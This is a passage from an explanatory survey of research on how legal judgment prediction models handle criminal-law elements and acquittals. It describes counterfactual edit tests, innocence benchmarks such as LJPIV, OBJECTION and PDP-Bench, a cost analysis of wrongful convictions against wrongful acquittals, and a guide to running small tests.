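- Theft becomes robbery if the thief uses violence to escape. In one version the thief sprays security guards with pepper, and in the other the thief hurts pursuers with a switchblade.
- A traffic accident becomes negligent homicide if it happens away from public roads. One version places it on a road where workers are repairing a sewer, and the other on a road closed for construction.

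The test uses two versions of each fact to distinguish knowledge of the legal rule from memory of common phrases. If a model has learned that being armed makes a seizure a robbery, the kind of weapon should matter little. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model kept the old charge, so lower is better.

| Model | Seizure, baton | Seizure, knife | Theft, pepper spray | Theft, switchblade | Accident, sewer repair | Accident, closed road |
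|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 82.5 | 83.0 | 77.5 | 47.0 | 92.0 | 89.5 |
| TopJudge | 73.5 | 45.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Attribute model | 93.5 | 91.0 | 87.5 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| BERT | 88.0 | 14.5 | 88.0 | 26.0 | 96.0 | 79.5 |
| Lawformer | 84.0 | 48.0 | 59.5 | 33.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 |

BERT kept "forcible seizure" in 88.0% of the cases with a baton but in only 14.5% of those with a knife. With 200 cases, the 95% confidence intervals are about 83% to 92% and 10% to 20%, so chance cannot explain the difference. BERT seems to have learned that knives go with robbery, much like the invented knife rule that was right in 96% of cases. Someone who tested only the knife would have concluded that BERT had learned the rule about weapons.

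The attribute model barely responded to either weapon, even though violence is one of the attributes it was trained on. An and colleagues think ten attributes are too coarse for about 200 charges, and the attributes omit some legal distinctions, such as the kind of road.

The traffic results look worst, with Lawformer keeping the old charge in about 98% of cases, but they are the hardest to interpret. A road with sewer repairs may still be open to traffic, so "traffic accident" could still be correct. The closed road is a clearer example, and Lawformer kept the old charge in 97.5% of those cases. An and colleagues also chose the accidents at random, and if nobody died in some of them, negligent homicide would be the wrong new charge for those cases. Even so, a model that had learned the rule about public roads should have dropped "traffic accident" for the closed road.

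These figures show only how often the predicted charge stayed the same. When BERT's label changed after the knife was added, the new label may have been robbery or something else, so BERT was right in at most 85.5% of cases.

### Deleting one element

To test the third principle, An and colleagues used the sentence labels in the 685 cases to delete every sentence about one element, then ran the models again. The models should then have returned "innocent". The table shows how often each model still returned the charge it had given for the complete description.

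| Model | Without subject | Without mental state | Without conduct | Without object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 84.4% | 77.7% | 57.2% | 69.3% |
| TopJudge | 77.2% | 66.6% | 57.4% | 64.4% |
| Attribute model | 82.6% | 75.3% | 61.9% | 74.0% |
| BERT | 92.0% | 86.6% | 70.4% | 82.6% |
| Lawformer | 92.4% | 88.0% | 71.2% | 84.1% |

Lawformer, the most accurate model, was also the least responsive to deletions. It predicted the same charge in 92.4% of cases after the subject was deleted and in 71.2% after the conduct was deleted. Its probability for "innocent" rose after each kind of deletion, but rarely enough to change the prediction. When any element other than conduct was deleted, its probability for the original charge usually stayed above 80%.

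TopJudge changed its label more often, but this does not show that it is better at presuming innocence, because a switch from robbery to theft also counts as a change. A less stable model will also switch more often when any part of the text is removed.

Conduct appears to matter most for all five models, but the deletions also differ in size. An and colleagues count about 3.3 sentences on conduct in an average case, 1.7 on mental state, 1.6 on the object and 1.2 on the subject. Deleting the conduct therefore removes nearly three times as many sentences as deleting the subject. Separating the effect of the content deleted from the effect of the amount deleted would require also deleting equal numbers of irrelevant sentences, and the study has no such control.

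### Three objections to these tests

One objection is that an element may be present even if the description does not mention it. If a theft description omits the defendant's age, few readers would conclude that the defendant is too young to be convicted, because the judgment usually gives the date of birth before the fact section. If a man pries open a dormitory door and leaves with two phones, a judge can infer the intent to steal even if the description does not state it. A model that still returns "theft" after the sentence about intent is removed may therefore be right.

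If the text contains all the evidence, the prosecution has not proved the missing element, and the presumption of innocence requires the court to acquit. The right answer therefore depends on whether the text is the whole case or only an extract, and An and colleagues' models were not given this information. A fair deletion test has to specify which it is and remove every fact from which a reader could infer the missing element.

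Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built such a test. The model receives a fact description and a named charge, and must answer whether the facts establish the charge. For each of 270 source cases, they prepared four versions:

- the full facts
- a shortened version that still supports the charge
- a shortened version that lacks at least one necessary condition
- a bare accusation that names the charge and gives no facts

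Under their instructions, a condition still has support if a reader can reasonably infer it from the remaining text. They made the two shortened versions as close in length as possible, so that a model could not do well by rejecting short texts. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, prepared the versions, two people with criminal-law training reviewed them, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements.

On the 70 cases from one source, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, accepted the charge in 85.0% of the versions without enough support and rejected it in 3.6% of those with enough. On the 200 cases from the other source, the figures were 63.0% and 3.3%. On 1,150 cases from CAIL2018, the same model accepted the charge for 97.7% of the full descriptions and 93.8% of the bare accusations. The objection about silence hardly applies to the bare accusations, because they contain nothing from which to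 infer intent or any other element.

Another objection is that the results of the deletion test may reflect the training set more than the type of model. An and colleagues trained their models on only about 231 innocent cases and far more convictions, so the models learned that "innocent" is almost never the right answer. This explanation would not help a defendant, but it would suggest that adding innocent cases is an easy fix.

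Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the repair is not so easy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 9,181 pairs of descriptions, where one description in each pair established the charge and the other did not. On new pairs of the same kind, the model's macro-F1 was 98.9%. But it also accepted the charge for all 1,150 bare accusations, and its average score in favour of the charge was higher for these (4.84) than for the full facts (4.59). Raising the threshold enough to cut acceptance of bare accusations to 12.5% also cut acceptance of the full descriptions to 18.7%.

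Wang and colleagues think the model may have learned features of how they constructed the pairs. In their training data, a charge usually failed because the text contained something exculpatory, such as a psychiatric report. A model could do well by detecting such statements, but a text with no facts contains none. Adding innocent cases may therefore teach a model to recognise a stated defence without teaching it to check that the facts support every element.

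The last objection is that edited text may look unnatural. An and colleagues inserted the same few facts into 200 descriptions. For example, a thief pepper-spraying security guards makes little sense in a burglary of an empty flat, and a model might respond to the oddity or ignore the addition. This objection cannot explain the gap between the results for the baton and the knife, because the two insertions have the same form. It is more serious for the deletions, which may leave the story incomplete.

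One answer is to fit each edit to its case, which takes a lot of labour. Wang and colleagues used a language model to write an altered version of each case and a second prompt to check it for contradictions and giveaways. Two of eight master's students in criminal law then independently read each of the 12,564 remaining pairs. A law professor decided the 1,492 pairs on which they disagreed. The team discarded 1,086 pairs in all, leaving 11,478 that cover 261 charges.

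### Results for language models in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues' pairs also work as a substitution test for language models. Each pair changes one condition of the three-stage test: an element of the offence, a justification such as self-defence, or culpability. Qwen3-8B accepted the charge for both members of 624 (54%) of the 1,147 pairs they used for development. Calculated from their counts by stage, the share was about 37% for pairs that changed an element of the offence, 54% for culpability and 91% for self-defence or necessity. When the conduct fitted the offence, self-defence or necessity hardly seemed to affect this model's answer.

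Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, in the version not trained to follow instructions. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It distinguishes edits that should change the result, such as a new mental state or a larger amount of money, from edits that should not, such as a paraphrase or a change to the defendant's education. A model that never changes its answer passes every test of the second kind, so researchers need both kinds.

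One study generated 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases from templates and asked models for all the applicable articles. After edits that should have changed the answer, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right articles in about 69% of cases. That is much better than the models of 2022 did, but the tasks differ. Some of the edits only add a fact such as the defendant's surrender, which changes the applicable articles but not the charge. The cases are also short, averaging about 135 Chinese characters, so they contain less irrelevant detail to mislead a model than a real judgment does.

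On groups of easily confused articles, GPT-5.2 chose exactly the right ones in 58.6% of the cases where at least one article in the group applied. It missed an applicable article in 39.4% of these cases and chose a wrong one from the group in 6.4%, so most of its errors were omissions.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, focused on edits that should not change the charge. For each of about 19,000 case descriptions, a model had to choose the right charge from four similar ones. They replaced words for the criminal elements with legal synonyms, added elements of a similar crime at the end of the facts, or added a sentence such as "It was a fine day." They also added opinions, such as a law student's view that the defendant had committed a different crime. None of the five language models tested was robust to these edits, and remarks about the conclusion, such as these opinions, were especially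 harmful. Prompting the models to reason step by step, or giving them examples or relevant articles, helped only partly. All five models, including GPT-3.5, are now old.

These tests depend on legal judgement, because an added fact should change the charge only if it completes the conditions for another one. *J&H* adds an element of a similar crime to the facts, and the right answer is supposed to stay the same, whereas An and colleagues add a weapon to a seizure, which changes the right answer. Both can be correct. But a researcher who adds "the defendant used violence" to a theft and expects no change has written a faulty test. For this reason, Hu and colleagues had legal experts annotate the elements and synonyms.

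### Methods meant to remove shortcuts

If models depend on wording that merely accompanies a charge, researchers could try to train them on causes instead. Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*, do this for groups of similar charges, such as fraud and extortion, in four steps:

1. A program extracts keywords from the fact descriptions. A language model removes those that are not legally relevant, such as names and places, and the program groups the rest into factors.
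2. A causal discovery algorithm uses statistical patterns to draw a graph of which factors influence each other and the charge. The data often leave the direction of an arrow open, so a language model with access to the law picks the most plausible one.
3. The program estimates each factor's effect on a charge, E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]. Here T is whether the factor is present and Y is whether the court chose the charge. For violence and robbery, it compares cases with violence to cases without it that are similar in other respects.
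4. A text classifier learns to predict the charge, with an extra penalty when its attention weights differ from the estimated effects. The penalty is λ Σ (aᵢ − gᵢ)², where aᵢ is the attention on word i, gᵢ is the scaled effect of its factor, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The method was 89.31% accurate on 30,183 CAIL2018 cases in five groups of easily confused charges, compared with 88.45% for an ordinary BERT. Its accuracy was 86.19% without the causal penalty, so the penalty helped this classifier. But a gain of less than one point over BERT does not show that the model has stopped using shortcuts.

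Liang and colleagues also checked the causal graph. When they replaced a factor with random noise, its estimated effect fell to nearly zero. When they added a random confounding variable or used only part of the data, the estimates hardly changed. These checks test the estimated effects of factors on the courts' decisions, but they do not show which facts the trained classifier depends on. To find that out, Liang and colleagues would have had to replace or delete an element and check the prediction, as An and colleagues did.

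A model does not necessarily use every pattern in its training data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied this outside law, with classifiers that decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data, the word "never" is often associated with contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava made small edits that removed such patterns without changing the meaning, then measured how much each model's probability for the associated label fell. Of ten patterns they checked this way, BERT relied on nine and a similar model, RoBERTa, on six, although both had trained on the same data. The association between knives and robbery in CAIL2018 therefore does not show that a given model uses it.

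Wang and colleagues tried to repair Qwen3-8B by changing its weights. They found a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates the two members of pairs it had judged correctly. They then adjusted weights in one layer to move wrongly accepted cases in that direction, with penalties for disturbing correct answers. The share of accepted charges fell from 93.8% to 10.3% for bare accusations, but also from 97.7% to 86.1% for full descriptions. The repair works better than raising the threshold, but it was only partial. On the 200 cases from the second source, the repaired model still accepted 49.5% of charges without enough support.

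*Which Changes Matter?* proposes LexGuard, a system that checks the elements outside the language model. It stores each article as a set of formal conditions on, for example, the person, the conduct, the mental state and the amount. Language models extract the facts, and a solver, a program that checks logical conditions, accepts an article only if its conditions hold. An and colleagues recommend a similar check on all the elements. After edits that should change the result, LexGuard found exactly the right articles in 77% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2 alone.

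The solver can only be as reliable as the facts it receives. On the articles that define offences, LexGuard scored 81% when an edit changed the conduct, but 51% when it changed the mental state or the defendant's role. The 51% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 edited cases. LexGuard's instructions tell the language model to choose "the most reasonable default" when information is missing, and for drug trafficking the default age is 18 or over. A practical system may need such defaults because judgments omit so much. But where the text is supposed to be all the evidence, a default fills in an element that the prosecution has not proved.

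### How to run a small test

A lawyer and a programmer could test a model on one pair of charges in a few days. They should choose two charges that the model can return and that differ in one element, and write down the article that separates them. Seizure and robbery work well because the law treats snatching while armed as robbery. Theft and fraud are harder, since the difference may lie in what the owner meant when handing over the property. For seizure and robbery, the testers should both add a weapon to a seizure and remove one from a robbery. Otherwise a model that tends to return "robbery" will look sensitive to the weapon.

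Next, they write the edits. For seizure, the programmer can count how often different weapons occur in the training data, or in a sample of judgments if the training data are not available. They then write at least three versions of each case:

- a common version that changes the charge, such as "the defendant was carrying a knife to threaten the owner"
- an uncommon version that changes it for the same reason, with a baton in place of the knife
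- a control that should leave the charge alone, with an umbrella that the defendant was carrying because of the rain

The three sentences should be about equally long and appear in the same place in the text. Two lawyers who do not know the intended answer should label each edited text, and the team should drop any case on which the lawyers disagree. The control for a deletion test is to delete an equally long passage that does not concern any element. The instructions should state that the text contains all the evidence and allow the answer "not established".

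The test should use only cases that the model labels correctly before the edit, since the effect of the edit is hard to interpret if the model already returned the wrong charge. With a language model, the team should fix the prompt in advance and run each text several times, because the answer may vary. A model may also keep the old charge because it has memorised the original judgment, so some of the cases should be newer than its training data.

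The number of cases depends on how precise the result has to be. To estimate a share p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the team needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. The number is largest when p is one half, which gives 96 cases for a margin of ten percentage points and 385 for five. For shares near 0 or 100%, the Wilson interval is more reliable than adding and subtracting the margin. With z = 1.96, it runs between

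(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Suppose the team edits 100 seizure cases and gets these invented results.

| Edit | Correct answer | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Robbery | 82% | 73% to 88% |
| Baton | Robbery | 31% | 23% to 41% |
| Umbrella | Forcible seizure | 96% | 90% to 98% |

Because the same 100 cases appear in each row, the team can compare the knife and the baton case by case. If the model is right only with the knife in 55 cases and only with the baton in four, the difference in accuracy is 51 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 40 to 62. If the team makes several edits of each kind to one case, it should resample whole cases when calculating intervals, as Wang and colleagues do, because edits to the same case are not independent. Where the model gives probabilities, the team can also measure how far the probability of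 the old charge falls after each edit, and so detect changes too small to alter the label.

In this example, the model relies on wording that goes with robbery and has not learned the rule about weapons. Low shares for both weapons would suggest that it ignores them. If both shares were high but the umbrella also changed the label, the model might be responding to any object in the defendant's hands, or to the edit itself. High shares in all three rows would be the best result. The team should then try other weapons, and a knife that the defendant had just bought for the kitchen and packed in a shopping bag. The lawyers should decide before the test whether the case with the kitchen knife is a robbery, because that may depend on why the defendant was carrying it.

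## Testing whether a model can find a defendant not guilty

The element tests start from convictions and change the facts. A more direct test uses cases in which the right answer is "not guilty", but researchers have few of these because Chinese courts almost never acquit.

### Why the usual data hide the problem

In 2024, Chinese courts acquitted 418 people in public prosecutions, or 0.03%, according to Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025). Caixin's *Why China's Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026) reports 3,221 acquittals from 2021 to 2025, 41.2% fewer than in the previous five years. China Justice Observer's *Acquittal Rate Stands at 0.058% in China (2018-2023)* (2023) gives a higher rate because it divides all 4,772 acquittals by the number of people whom prosecutors charged, although 2,097 of those acquittals came from private prosecutions.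 The other 2,675 give a rate of about 0.03%.

Acquittals are rare partly because prosecutors screen cases before trial. From 2018 to 2022 they dropped the cases of about 211,000 people for insufficient evidence (Cao, 2023, *Judicial authorities elaborate on efforts to prevent miscarriages of justice*). That is about 79 people for every defendant acquitted in a public prosecution. Prosecutors also drop cases for other reasons, such as the crime being minor. In 2025 they chose not to prosecute 40.6% of juvenile suspects (China Daily, 2026, *Youth crime declines amid intervention*).

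Screening probably doesn't fully explain why acquittals are rare. Legal experts told Caixin that courts avoid the risk of acquitting, and that prosecutors' performance reviews depend on conviction rates. If they are right, some of the convicted defendants in datasets such as CAIL2018 should have been acquitted.

Accuracy barely reflects whether a model can find a defendant not guilty. If 10 of 10,000 defendants are innocent, a model that always convicts loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. At the 2024 rate it would lose 0.03 points. Macro-F1 is not much better. Adding "innocent" to CAIL2018's 202 charges makes 203 labels, and a model that never predicts "innocent" loses at most about half a point.

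Two error rates show the problem more clearly. The false guilty rate is the share of innocent defendants whom a model labels guilty. The false acquittal rate is the share of guilty defendants whom it labels not guilty. Neither rate depends on the proportion of defendants who are innocent, but measuring the false guilty rate requires a reasonable number of innocent defendants.

### Innocent cases written by a language model

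Zhang and colleagues made such cases by rewriting convictions. Their benchmark, LJPIV (Legal Judgment Prediction with Innocent Verdicts), uses cases from CAIL2018 and from ELAM and LeCaRD, two Chinese datasets built for finding similar cases. They worked in four steps:

1. A language model trained on about 100 annotated examples picked out the sentences relevant to the three-stage test, so that later edits would leave the rest alone.
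2. For a random half of the cases, a program retrieved the law on the charge. A language model then rewrote the selected sentences so that the defendant was innocent at one of the three stages.
3. The language model checked the new text for contradictions and errors of common sense.
4. Five annotators each checked a random 20% of the rewritten cases against the law and corrected the faulty ones. They repeated this until a round found no faults, which took five rounds.

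The check was necessary. In one faulty case, the language model had treated a fracture as a minor injury. But some of the innocent labels may still be wrong, because the rewriting could make a defendant deaf, mute or blind, which does not remove guilt under Chinese law. The CAIL2018 test set has 560 cases, of which 280 are labelled innocent, 56 of them for lack of culpability. If the rewriting used these disabilities as often as it used each of the other two conditions, youth and mental illness, about 19 innocent labels are wrong.

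Zhang and colleagues then tested DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese language model fine-tuned on legal data, including 27,000 examples of judgment prediction. It named the right charge in 61.07% of the guilty cases and returned "innocent" in 0% of the innocent ones, so its overall accuracy was 30.54%.

To get better results, they split the question into three prompts. The first asks for the charge, the second whether the defendant acted in self-defence or out of necessity, and the third whether the defendant lacked criminal responsibility for one of the listed reasons. The system returns the charge only if the second and third answers are both "no". They also fine-tuned models on 1,120 LJPIV cases. The table shows accuracy and macro-F1, in percent, for Qwen2-7B, a small general language model.

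| Method | CAIL2018 cases | ELAM cases | LeCaRD cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 29.8 / 27.1 | 22.4 / 15.9 | 22.5 / 21.6 |
| Three prompts | 50.7 / 32.7 | 38.6 / 18.5 | 42.5 / 31.7 |
| Three prompts and fine-tuning | 87.0 / 67.4 | 68.0 / 23.5 | 56.3 / 20.2 |

Fine-tuning helped most on cases from the same source as the training data. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose less and macro-F1 stayed very low. Since half of the cases are innocent, a model that always answered "innocent" would be 50% accurate. On the 80 LeCaRD cases, the fine-tuned model was 56.3% accurate, which is only five more correct answers, and its macro-F1 was lower than before fine-tuning. It had probably learned to answer "innocent" more often, without getting much better at recognising who was innocent or which charge applied to the rest.

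### A defence lawyer at each stage

In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee try to reduce wrongful convictions without any training. Their system, also called OBJECTION, prompts one language model to act as both judge and defence lawyer. At each of the three stages, the model first answers as the judge. As the lawyer, it then gives the best objections to that answer, quoting the facts. A final prompt tells it to answer again, accepting only the objections consistent with the facts. The system stops as soon as a stage ends in the defendant's favour.

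One of their examples is a Korean case in which a 76-year-old man lost money at cards, came back with a knife and stabbed the defendant. Someone took the knife away. The defendant then held the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, until the police came, and the man died. The model first answered that this was not self-defence, because the danger had passed. The lawyer pointed out that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice. The model then answered that the defendant's conduct was justified. The lawyer added no facts, but drew attention to ones that the first answer had given little weight.

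Jeong and Lee tested the system on real acquittals as well as invented ones. Their Natural Innocent dataset has 3,412 first-instance judgments from South Korean criminal courts, of which 2,121 are acquittals and 1,291 are convictions. They found the acquittals by searching the courts' reasoning for phrases such as "lack of proof" and "self-defence", and a police investigator checked which of the three stages each one belonged to.

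On these cases, OBJECTION had a false guilty rate of 16.69%, compared with 82.93% for a model fine-tuned on LJPIV. Both used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Qwen2.5-7B without fine-tuning or a lawyer had a rate of 84.49% when Jeong and Lee used three-stage prompts and gave it a list of the criminal elements found in the text.

Adding the lawyer also led to more wrongful acquittals. On the invented cases from CAIL2018, it lowered the false guilty rate from 53.21% to 10.71% but raised the false acquittal rate from 3.93% to 33.93%. On the Korean cases, the false acquittal rate rose from 9.99% to 31.29%.

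On the Korean cases, the lawyer made the model better at distinguishing innocent defendants from guilty ones, not just more lenient towards everyone. Without the lawyer, the model labelled 90% of the guilty defendants and 84% of the innocent ones guilty, so its label was almost unrelated to the court's verdict. With the lawyer, it labelled 69% of the guilty defendants and 17% of the innocent ones guilty. The evidence from the ELAM cases is less favourable. Removing the lawyer from the full system there raised the false guilty rate from 23.2% to 38.8% but lowered the false acquittal rate from 21.6% to 2.0%, so the lawyer mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

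Some of the wrongful acquittals may be easy to avoid. Of the 404 on the Korean cases, 370 happened at the first stage. In about 68% of these, the model reasoned that the conduct fitted the offence but then labelled it as not fitting. Jeong and Lee report that this inconsistency was much rarer in larger commercial models.

However, the lawyer helped the commercial models less. On the Korean cases, it lowered the false guilty rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 76.75% to 61.95%, and that of GPT-4.1 mini only from 59.71% to 58.46%. The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 36.73% to 46.39%. The fall to 16.69% was for one small model, and the method's effect on the strongest current models is unknown.

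*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 newer language models, including GPT-5.5, play US jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. The models gave a verdict on each case with and without a statement from the defendant, such as a claim to have acted out of fear. The statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model, and made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average, so an argument for the defence does not necessarily move a model towards acquittal. The cases have no correct verdict, so the results do not show that the models were wrong to ignore the statements. Wu also notes that human jurors often react similarly.

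### How models learn the cues of invented cases

The results suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise innocence in invented cases rather than in real ones. Its false guilty rate was 9.29% on invented cases from CAIL2018, 47.60% on invented cases from ELAM and 82.93% on the Korean acquittals. On the Korean cases it labelled only about half of the guilty defendants guilty, so it was more likely to give a guilty label to an innocent defendant than to a guilty one.

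Jeong and Lee compare an invented text with a real one. In the invented text, a man chokes his wife to stop her from jumping off a building. He continues until she no longer reacts, then locks the door in case someone comes in and hurts her. The story makes little sense, and the text states his innocent purpose outright. In the real text, a passenger punches a driver beside the road, the two grapple, and the passenger hits his head when they fall and later dies. This text also mentions the driver's purpose, to restrain the passenger, but the events are plausible, and a judge has to infer the driver's innocence from who attacked first and how the fall happened.

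A model can easily pick up such cues, because in LJPIV a language model rewrote all of the innocent cases and none of the guilty ones. Any trace of the rewriting, such as an odd motive or an explicit excuse, therefore predicts the label. Training rewards a classifier for using that trace, just as it would for connecting knives with robbery.

When Jeong and Lee added their defence lawyer to the fine-tuned model, the model labelled 98.93% of the guilty defendants in the CAIL2018 cases not guilty. A likely reason is that the lawyer's text always contains excuses, and the model had learned to treat excuses as a sign of innocence. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that a model trained on altered cases accepted every bare accusation, since those contained no excuses.

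The model may also have done worse on the Korean cases because it was trained on Chinese ones. Korean courts apply different statutes and write their judgments in a different style. The ELAM cases are Chinese and invented, yet the false guilty rate on them was five times as high as on CAIL2018. Some of the decline therefore comes from a change of source, whether or not the cases are real. Separating the two causes would require real Chinese acquittals, and the largest set mentioned so far is the 462 innocent cases that An and colleagues collected.

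The researchers could make the invented cases more useful by having the same language model rewrite the guilty cases too, changing only facts that do not affect guilt. Rewriting would then no longer predict the label. If accuracy fell sharply, the model being tested had been using traces of the rewriting.

Real acquittals are also imperfect test cases. In 1,464 of the 2,121 Korean acquittals, the court found that the offence was not established, often because the prosecution had not proved it. If the input contains only the prosecutor's account, it may contain no sign of innocence, and a judge given only that text might convict too. A low false guilty rate on such cases could come from a general tendency to predict not guilty, or from differences in wording between acquittals and convictions, a form of leakage that an audit should look for.

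### Choosing between the two errors

Which system is best depends on how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a wrongful acquittal. Jeong and Lee quote the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose that a model could give a reliable probability p that the defendant is guilty, and that a wrongful conviction is C times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and acquitting has an expected cost of p, so the model should convict only if

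p > C / (C + 1).

For C = 10, the threshold is about 91%. For C = 1 it is 50%.

The systems tested here return labels, so the comparison has to use their error rates. The table applies three values of C to results on the Korean cases with Qwen2.5-7B. In the debate method, several copies of the model argue about the verdict without a fixed role for the defence. The error scores are for 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants, with one point for each less serious error and ten for each more serious one.

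| Method | False guilty rate | False acquittal rate | Cost if wrongful acquittal is 10 times worse | Cost if both are equally bad | Cost if wrongful conviction is 10 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "guilty" | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Three stages, no lawyer | 84.5% | 10.0% | 184 | 94 | 855 |
| Debate | 43.0% | 5.3% | 96 | 48 | 435 |
| OBJECTION | 16.7% | 31.3% | 330 | 48 | 198 |

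OBJECTION is clearly the best choice for someone who accepts the maxim. Someone who worries more about wrongful acquittals would choose the debate method, which is only slightly better than always convicting. If wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, the two systems perform almost equally well.

The ranking also depends on how many defendants are innocent. Suppose these error rates applied to 10,000 cases with 10 innocent defendants. The debate method would clear about six of the 10 and acquit about 530 guilty people. OBJECTION would clear about eight and acquit about 3,100 guilty people. Always convicting would then do the least total harm unless a wrongful conviction were at least 94 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

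That calculation treats prosecution as strong evidence of guilt, since nearly everyone charged is convicted. The presumption of innocence does not let a court reason this way about an individual defendant, whom it must judge on the evidence in the case. It therefore makes sense to report the two error rates separately and not only a total that depends on the mix of cases. Anyone using a model to look for possible wrongful prosecutions would still need to know the mix, because it determines how many of the "not guilty" labels are wrong.

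### Decisions by prosecutors

Another source of real cases is the decisions that prosecutors make before trial. The benchmark in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, called PDP-Bench, has 4,630 of them, covering 190 charges. The model receives information about the suspect, the history of the procedure, and the facts with a list of the evidence. It must choose one of four outcomes:

- Prosecution, when the facts are clear and the evidence is sufficient.
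- Non-prosecution for insufficient evidence, when the evidence still falls short after further investigation.
- Statutory non-prosecution, when there was no crime or the law excludes liability.
- Discretionary non-prosecution, when there was a crime but it is minor and needs no punishment.

Statutory non-prosecution comes closest to a finding of innocence, but it also covers suspects who have died and offences that happened too long ago to prosecute, so a suspect whose case ends this way may well have committed the act.

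Lu and colleagues tested seven models, collecting one answer per case from each. The table shows F1 by outcome for five of them and leaves out two smaller open models.

| Model | Prosecution | Insufficient evidence | Statutory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
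| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The models are much better than DISC-LawLLM, which never returned "innocent", but they are weak on the two outcomes that depend most on legal judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on prosecution and one of the worst on statutory non-prosecution. Each of these models had a macro-F1 0.12 to 0.18 lower on the four outcomes than on CAIL2018 charges, although there are over 200 charges to choose from. The two tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model's charge score is clearly a poor estimate of how well it screens cases.

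One of the errors concerned a village officer who had forged compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right facts but treated the officer as a state official, for whom the threshold for a crime is 30,000 yuan, and recommended prosecution. The prosecutors decided that paying out this kind of compensation did not make the officer a state official, so the 60,000 yuan threshold for company staff applied and there was no crime.

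Lu and colleagues tried several ways to improve the results. The first was longer reasoning, which they tested on 100 cases, 25 for each outcome, with eight answers per case. It often helped, but not consistently. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.4's F1 on statutory non-prosecution rose from 0.54 to 0.78, while its F1 on discretionary non-prosecution fell from 0.45 to 0.38. At the highest setting, its macro-F1 was 0.41, lower than the 0.58 it scored without reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at its medium setting, with 0.81.

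Fine-tuning on legal data had mixed effects on small models. It halved one model's macro-F1, from 0.42 to 0.21, and hardly changed another's. A third fine-tuned model, LegalOne-R1-8B, scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size. LegalOne's F1 was higher on statutory non-prosecution (0.55 compared with 0.33) but lower on prosecution (0.81 compared with 0.93), so its higher macro-F1 appears to come partly from recommending prosecution less often.

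Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for choosing the same outcome as the prosecutors, and varied how many of the 2,000 training cases had each outcome. When 55% of them were cases of insufficient evidence, the model found 91% of such cases in the test, up from 24%, but only 8% of its "insufficient evidence" labels were right, down from 64%. It had learned to give the label that training rewarded most often. The results were less extreme when the training cases had equal numbers of each outcome. F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.45 on insufficient evidence and from 0.22 to 0.29 on discretionary non-prosecution, but fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on statutory non-prosecution.

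These experiments used a small model and the simplest possible reward, so they do not rule out that better training would help. Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding the reasoning as well as the outcome. They ran the larger models between February and April 2026, and newer ones have appeared since, so the scores in the table probably understate what current models can do.

### When the evidence is insufficient

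A model that must answer "guilty" or "not guilty" cannot indicate that the file is incomplete. For a prosecutor, an answer of "incomplete" can lead to more investigation, but in court it counts as an acquittal.

Insufficient evidence was the easiest kind of non-prosecution for all the models in the table to identify. This may be because PDP-Bench, unlike CAIL2018, includes a list of the evidence. It may also be because the procedural history mentions any further investigation. Prosecutors can drop a case for insufficient evidence only after sending it back for further investigation, so a mention of one is a strong hint. A model could use that hint without weighing the evidence. Testing the models again without the procedural history would show how much they depend on it.

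Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on this outcome, sometimes misjudged the evidence. In one case, a livestock official had certified a nephew's sheep farm for a subsidy of 100,000 yuan, although the farm did not qualify. The official denied intending to take the money and had never handled it. After two rounds of further investigation, the prosecutors decided they could not prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended prosecution, treating the official's part in organising the application as proof of intent.

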